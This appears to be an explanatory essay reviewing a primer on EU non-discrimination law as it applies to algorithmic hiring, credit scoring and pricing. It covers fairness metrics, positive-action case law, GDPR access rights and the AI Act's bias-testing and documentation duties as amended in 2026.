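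Such errors are likely in practice. A model trained on past hiring decisions also learns the recruiters' prejudices, and later performance reviews may be similarly biased. Some research data are even less reliable. Fabris and colleagues describe a collection of 10,000 YouTube clips for which online crowd workers judged whether the speaker deserved a job interview. They warn against treating such judgments as ground truth.

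Even an accurate rating may measure something irrelevant to the job. Fabris and colleagues imagine a cleaning company that rejects every application with spelling errors, which excludes most applicants with an immigrant background. People can clean well without spelling well, so the company discriminates indirectly. A law firm may apply the same rule because lawyers write for a living. If an auditor compares only applicants who spell equally well, both employers satisfy conditional demographic parity. The law treats the two employers differently because only the law firm's work justifies selecting applicants by spelling.

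Metrics are more useful when a court asks whether a less harmful alternative existed, because they can be used to compare two systems. LinkedIn tested a method that re-ranks search results so that the top candidates reflect the gender balance of everyone who meets the recruiter's requirements. The results became more balanced without becoming significantly less useful. Evidence like this would undermine an employer's claim that its own skewed ranking was necessary. However, LinkedIn's method uses gender to decide who moves up, which could itself be unlawful in Europe.

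None of the four metrics tests for direct discrimination, which concerns how an organisation treats a person. An employer could reject one woman for being a woman, select another to compensate and still achieve demographic parity. Counterfactual fairness comes closer because it tests whether the decision would change if the same applicant belonged to another group. EU law allows a similar comparison between a claimant and a hypothetical person who "would be" treated better. But applying the metric requires a causal model of how group membership influences everything else on a CV, and the parties might never agree on that model.

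### Separate thresholds and positive action

The employer could close the gap by giving each group its own pass mark. The software selected 83 people in total, so demographic parity would mean about 42 interviews for each group. Computer scientists call this kind of correction post-processing because it changes a model's outputs after training.

Some applicants from group A would then not get an interview, although they would have got one with the same score in group B. That is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic, and the employer cannot justify it by pointing to a better metric. The employer would have to rely on the exception for positive action, which covers measures that compensate for disadvantage. EU law permits such measures but does not require them, and the Court of Justice interprets the exception strictly.

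In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. It accepted a similar rule in *Marschall* (1997) because the employer still had to assess each candidate individually and could choose a man for reasons specific to him. A separate pass mark looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* because it operates automatically, and it goes further because it can favour someone with a lower score.

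The Court has been more lenient about interviews. In *Badeck* (2000), it accepted a German rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were under-represented, because an interview offers only a chance at the job. This ruling might allow the employer to invite all 30 qualified applicants from group B. To reach 42, the employer would need to invite 12 more, whom the ruling would not clearly cover unless the employer can show that the recruiters underrated them.

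The employer could also achieve parity by cutting group A's interviews to 31, as some fairness algorithms do. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* points out that this conflicts with the Court's case law. *Cresco* (2019) concerned a public holiday that Austrian law gave only to members of certain churches. The Court held that a private employer had to extend the benefit to other workers until the legislature restored equal treatment. Offering more interviews is harder than extending a holiday, because the employer may only have time for 83.

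The legality of post-processing is therefore uncertain. Fabris and colleagues leave open whether it is lawful only if it equalises the chances of equally qualified candidates. At a minimum, they advise human oversight and a check on how the correction affects vulnerable individuals, such as single parents.

Correcting the cause of the gap is usually safer. The employer could have better-trained recruiters rate the applicants again, drop a requirement that the job does not need, or rebalance the training data. The software then applies one standard to everybody and does not need data on an applicant's group to make a decision. Vendors often remove proxies for this reason, but the studies that Fabris and colleagues reviewed found that this helps with large disparities and does little about smaller ones. The improvement also may not last once the software is used on real applicants.

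### Metrics as evidence

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) find a "critical incompatibility" between European discrimination law and existing work on automated fairness. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how much harm is too much and which evidence counts. Wachter and her co-authors call this contextual equality and consider it a strength of the law. But they warn that, without a common standard of evidence, developers can choose whichever metric favours them. They also warn that people often recognise discrimination by humans intuitively, whereas a rejected applicant cannot see how an algorithm treated everyone else.

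They therefore propose that courts and companies routinely use a statistic called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones, among people who are alike in some relevant respect. In the hiring example, group B makes up 59% of all rejected applicants but only 37% of those selected, a disparity of 22 percentage points. But the disparity is zero once the comparison takes account of the rating, because group B makes up a third of both the rejected and the selected among qualified applicants, and 64% of both among unqualified ones.

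Reporting the figure with and without the condition would show a judge exactly how much of the gap the employer attributes to qualifications, but the judge would still have to decide whether the rating justifies discounting that part of the gap. Wachter and colleagues accept this, since they want consistent evidence, not automatic verdicts. The main risk is that a standard statistic becomes an unofficial threshold, as the 80% rule has for many developers.

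*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* is more sceptical about fairness metrics. It finds overlaps between fairness research and the law, for example between conditional metrics and objective justification. But the Court of Justice rarely relies on statistics and does not always explain which comparisons it considers fair, so developers cannot derive a target value from its judgments. The article advises developers to explain why a certain distribution of benefits and burdens is right in their setting. That is good advice, though a claimant who needs evidence to start her case may find Wachter's statistic more useful.

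Two of the primer's authors, Baranowska and Zuiderveen Borgesius, also co-wrote *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software after its release. It states that a court may find discrimination even if a system looks fair on a given metric, and that a measured disadvantage may still be lawful. It nevertheless recommends metrics for identifying risks. The paper describes a monitoring tool developed with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. The platform's staff wanted alerts when a metric crosses a threshold, and results for individual jobs and companies, because averages can hide bias. For example, if software favours men for mechanics' jobs and women for nursery jobs, the figures for the whole platform may look balanced.

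The hiring survey by Fabris and colleagues, which all four of the primer's authors co-wrote, compares 21 fairness measures and concludes that "no single measure provides a complete picture". The survey also shows that practical constraints can determine the choice of measure. In its hypothetical example, a recruitment firm rejects metrics like equalised odds because it learns too late which candidates were suitable. It chooses the ratio of selection rates, which it can calculate at once and explain to clients.

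When Global Witness tested Facebook's job advertisements, it could see how many men and women received each one, but not how many could have received it. It therefore could not calculate selection rates and instead used men's and women's shares of the audience, a cruder measure that outside auditors often use. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights still accepted these shares as enough for a presumption of discrimination.

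Differences in error rates can also be evidence of discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that in the Breeze case, the institute interpreted "access" to a service broadly, so an app that works sufficiently worse for non-white users gives them less access. In 2022 a student complained that the face recognition in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The institute presumed discrimination, based on her experience and on research into face recognition's uneven error rates. The university then had to show what had happened in her own exams. It did so, and in October 2023 the institute rejected her claim that the software had discriminated against her.

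## What do data protection, AI and consumer law add?

The non-discrimination directives depend heavily on individual lawsuits. A rejected applicant has to notice that something is wrong, collect evidence and risk the cost of a case she may lose, even if an equality body helps her. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues therefore also introduce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and consumer law, which rely more on public authorities for enforcement. A data protection authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, without waiting for a victim to sue. Parts of consumer law also allow competitors to go to court.

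The primer describes non-discrimination law as concerned with results, so that a discriminatory outcome is illegal however it came about. Data protection, AI and consumer law instead regulate the process, such as how a company collects training data and tests its model. This distinction is useful but slightly too neat, because a court that decides whether a disadvantage is justified also examines how the organisation chose its method and whether it considered alternatives. Following the prescribed process is also no defence, so an employer can lose a discrimination case over software that the vendor tested and documented perfectly.

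### Access to evidence

In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born engineer applied twice for a software job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination and wanted to know whom the company had hired. The Court of Justice held that non-discrimination law gave her no right to that information. The Court added, though the primer doesn't mention it, that an employer's refusal to disclose anything can be one of the facts that shift the burden of proof to the employer.

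The GDPR also lets people ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about them (Article 15). If the organisation made an automated decision, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" as well. Article 22 defines such decisions as those made without meaningful human involvement that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. Only the right to an explanation depends on an automated decision, although the primer suggests that access to the data does too.

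Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Ola and Uber used these rights in Amsterdam. In 2021 a court ordered Ola to tell its drivers the main criteria behind an automated decision and the role each criterion played, so that they could check whether the decision was lawful. According to the primer, the appeal court ruled that companies must also explain how much weight each main feature had in the individual case and why those features were central. With this explanation, a driver can see whether the system relied on a feature that correlates with ethnicity.

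Companies could try to avoid these duties by having one firm calculate a score and an employee of another sign the refusal. The Court of Justice largely prevented this in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning probably applies to a vendor that scores job applicants for recruiters who nearly always follow the ranking.

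A later Austrian case clarified what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring company, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, says that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. The Court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. This could help someone who suspects discrimination. If a different postcode would have got her the contract, for example, postcode may be a proxy for a protected characteristic.

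Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company must then show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

The primer overstates the GDPR's effect when it says that the regulation has "dramatically shifted" the position after *Meister*. An explanation under the GDPR covers one person's case, whereas a claim of indirect discrimination usually requires a comparison between groups. In the earlier hiring example, a rejected applicant from group B might learn that the software gave her a low score for spelling, but not that it selected 31 people from her group and 52 from the other. To show that, many applicants would have to pool their answers, perhaps through a trade union or a campaign group.

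The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would let an organisation refuse an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might use this rule to refuse a request from someone who is preparing a discrimination claim. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's plans would weaken workers' data rights.

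The proposal is still under negotiation. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). They want to keep the current definition of personal data (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The definition matters because the right of access covers only personal data. They also plan to make personal data easier to use for training AI, which Rudl (2026) criticises in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"). Members of the European Parliament have tabled 1,840 amendments, some of which would strengthen people's rights and others weaken them further (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU:s nya dataskyddsregler*).

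### Why is it hard to test for ethnic bias?

To check its own software for discrimination by comparing selection rates between ethnic groups, an employer needs to know the applicants' ethnicity. But Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

The primer's version of 12 April 2024 wrongly lists age as a special category of data under Article 9 of the GDPR. Neither age nor gender is a special category, so an employer can test for age and gender bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A developer who relied on the primer might skip testing for age bias, which is one of the easiest checks. Of the other characteristics in the directives, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation clearly fall under Article 9, and disability usually does because information about it is health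 data.

One exception is explicit consent, but a company can rarely obtain it from everyone in a dataset. Those who agree may also differ from those who refuse, which would distort the test, and job applicants may not feel free to say no. Inferring ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the problem because, as the primer explains, the Court of Justice interpreted Article 9 in *Meta Platforms* (2023) as also covering data that merely reveal a sensitive trait. Article 9 contains no exception for correcting bias, and the primer calls this "a direct clash" between non-discrimination and data protection law.

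The AI Act of 2024 resolved part of this clash. It allowed providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to use special categories of data to find and correct bias, but only in high-risk systems, meaning those in uses or products on which the Act places its heaviest duties, such as recruitment. The primer called this limit "short-sighted", and the EU has since removed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the regulation's preamble, deployers can cause bias too, and bias also occurs outside the high-risk list, for example in tools that assess applications for permits. A dating app like Breeze could rely on the new article to test its matching system for ethnic bias.

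The use of the data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. Outside the original group of high-risk providers, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The organisation then has to meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
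- It limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It gives access only to authorised people who are bound to confidentiality, and documents that access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed these data and why others would not do.

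The ban on sharing could make testing difficult in recruitment, where the employer usually knows the applicants and a vendor controls the model. Article 4a doesn't say whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party, so an outside audit carries some legal risk. The duty to delete is sensible for privacy, but a company that monitors its system continuously may have to collect the data again for every round of tests.

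The exception also applies only to AI, so a company that sets prices with a simple postcode table, as Dazure apparently did, cannot use it. An employer that wants to check its human recruiters cannot use it either. For the systems and deployers added in 2026, the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. It also does not oblige applicants to state their ethnicity.

The European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion on the draft on 20 January 2026. They did not oppose a wider exception, but to prevent abuse they wanted it limited to cases where bias could have sufficiently serious effects. Their concern is reasonable, because a database of applicants' ethnicity is dangerous if it leaks, and a dishonest employer could use it to discriminate.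 The final text requires strict necessity, but the harms it lists are broad enough to cover most bias that a developer would want to test for.

### What must developers of high-risk systems do?

Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and software that monitors students during exams. The entry on recruitment includes targeted job advertisements, so a system like the one in the Meta case is probably high-risk. Housing, car insurance and dating apps are not on the list.

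The primer appeared before the Act was final and cites draft numbers. The current ones are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text:

| Subject | Primer, 12 April 2024 | AI Act, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9 | Article 9 |
| Data quality | Article 10 | Article 10 |
| Sensitive data for bias tests | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
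| Technical documentation | Article 11, Annex IV | Article 11, Annex IV |
| Feedback loops | Article 15(3) | Article 15(4) |
| Powers of equality authorities | Articles 59 and 64 | Article 77 |

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to identify risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and to reduce them until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds it defined in advance. This makes it harder for the provider to calculate several fairness metrics and report only the most flattering one, although it still chooses which metric to use.

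Article 10 of the AI Act contains its most explicit duties on bias. Providers must examine their datasets for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law", and take measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act does not define discrimination, so developers need the legal tests in the directives to know which biases to look for. Even accurate data can produce an unfair system, because records such as users' clicks reflect existing habits.

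The technical documentation must describe the tests and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", and include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The primer says that developers must document and disclose this information, but the documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify some systems, not the public. Customers who buy the software receive instructions that state, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. These provisions don't entitle a rejected applicant to the documentation or the instructions.

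Article 15(4) of the AI Act concerns systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The primer's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist slurs. Job advertising is a clearer example. If a system shows a mechanic's job mostly to men, most of the clicks will come from men, and the system will treat those clicks as evidence that women are not interested.

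Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that some member states had not yet set up their authorities. Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A vendor could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting these requirements. Non-discrimination law applies to that tool from its release, and Article 4a already lets the vendor test it for ethnic bias.

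### Can equality authorities audit AI systems?

The primer says the AI Act empowers national non-discrimination authorities to conduct AI audits, but the final Act gives them narrower powers. The comparison of the old and new text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows that they may obtain information and documents. If these do not reveal whether discrimination occurred, they may ask the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the AI Act, to organise a technical test of a high-risk system. The regulator must involve them closely, but the Act does not let them run the test themselves.

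The 2026 regulation also changed how equality authorities obtain documents. Previously, an authority could request documentation on an Annex III system directly and only had to inform the regulator. Now it must ask the regulator, which obtains the material from the company if necessary and must respond without undue delay. This adds a step, but the right to information is no longer limited to Annex III systems. Equality authorities also keep any direct powers they have under other laws, including the investigative powers in the 2024 directives on equality bodies.

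Equality authorities' new route to documents about AI systems will be of limited use until the documentation duties apply, because many of the most useful documents do not have to exist before then. Confidentiality rules also mean that an authority cannot freely pass what it receives to the person who complained. The European Commission's AI Office regulates AI built into very large platforms such as Facebook, so a national authority investigating job advertisements there may depend on that office.

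### Personalised prices

A web shop can use what it knows about a customer to estimate how much she is willing to pay. Since a 2019 reform, the Consumer Rights Directive has required traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. A trader that fails to do so commits an unfair commercial practice, and competitors, consumer organisations or, in some countries, a consumer authority can take it to court.

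The directive requires sellers to disclose personalised prices, but does not ban them or limit how far they may differ. Some of these prices benefit people with little money, for example when a shop offers a discount to customers who would otherwise not buy. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* cites surveys in which consumers strongly dislike personalised pricing, and predicts that disclosing it will damage a seller's reputation. It describes the duty as a clever use of public opinion. Disclosure probably works best against well-known brands, and less well if every competitor displays the same notice and customers stop reading it.

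The notice also reveals little about discrimination. The shop must say that it personalised the price, but not which data it used or what other customers paid. If its system charges people of a certain ethnic origin more on average, they can rely on the Racial Equality Directive, but they would first have to discover the difference. The primer expresses hope that audits under the AI Act will reveal more about online pricing. That looks unlikely for ordinary shops, because the only pricing Annex III covers is for life and health insurance.
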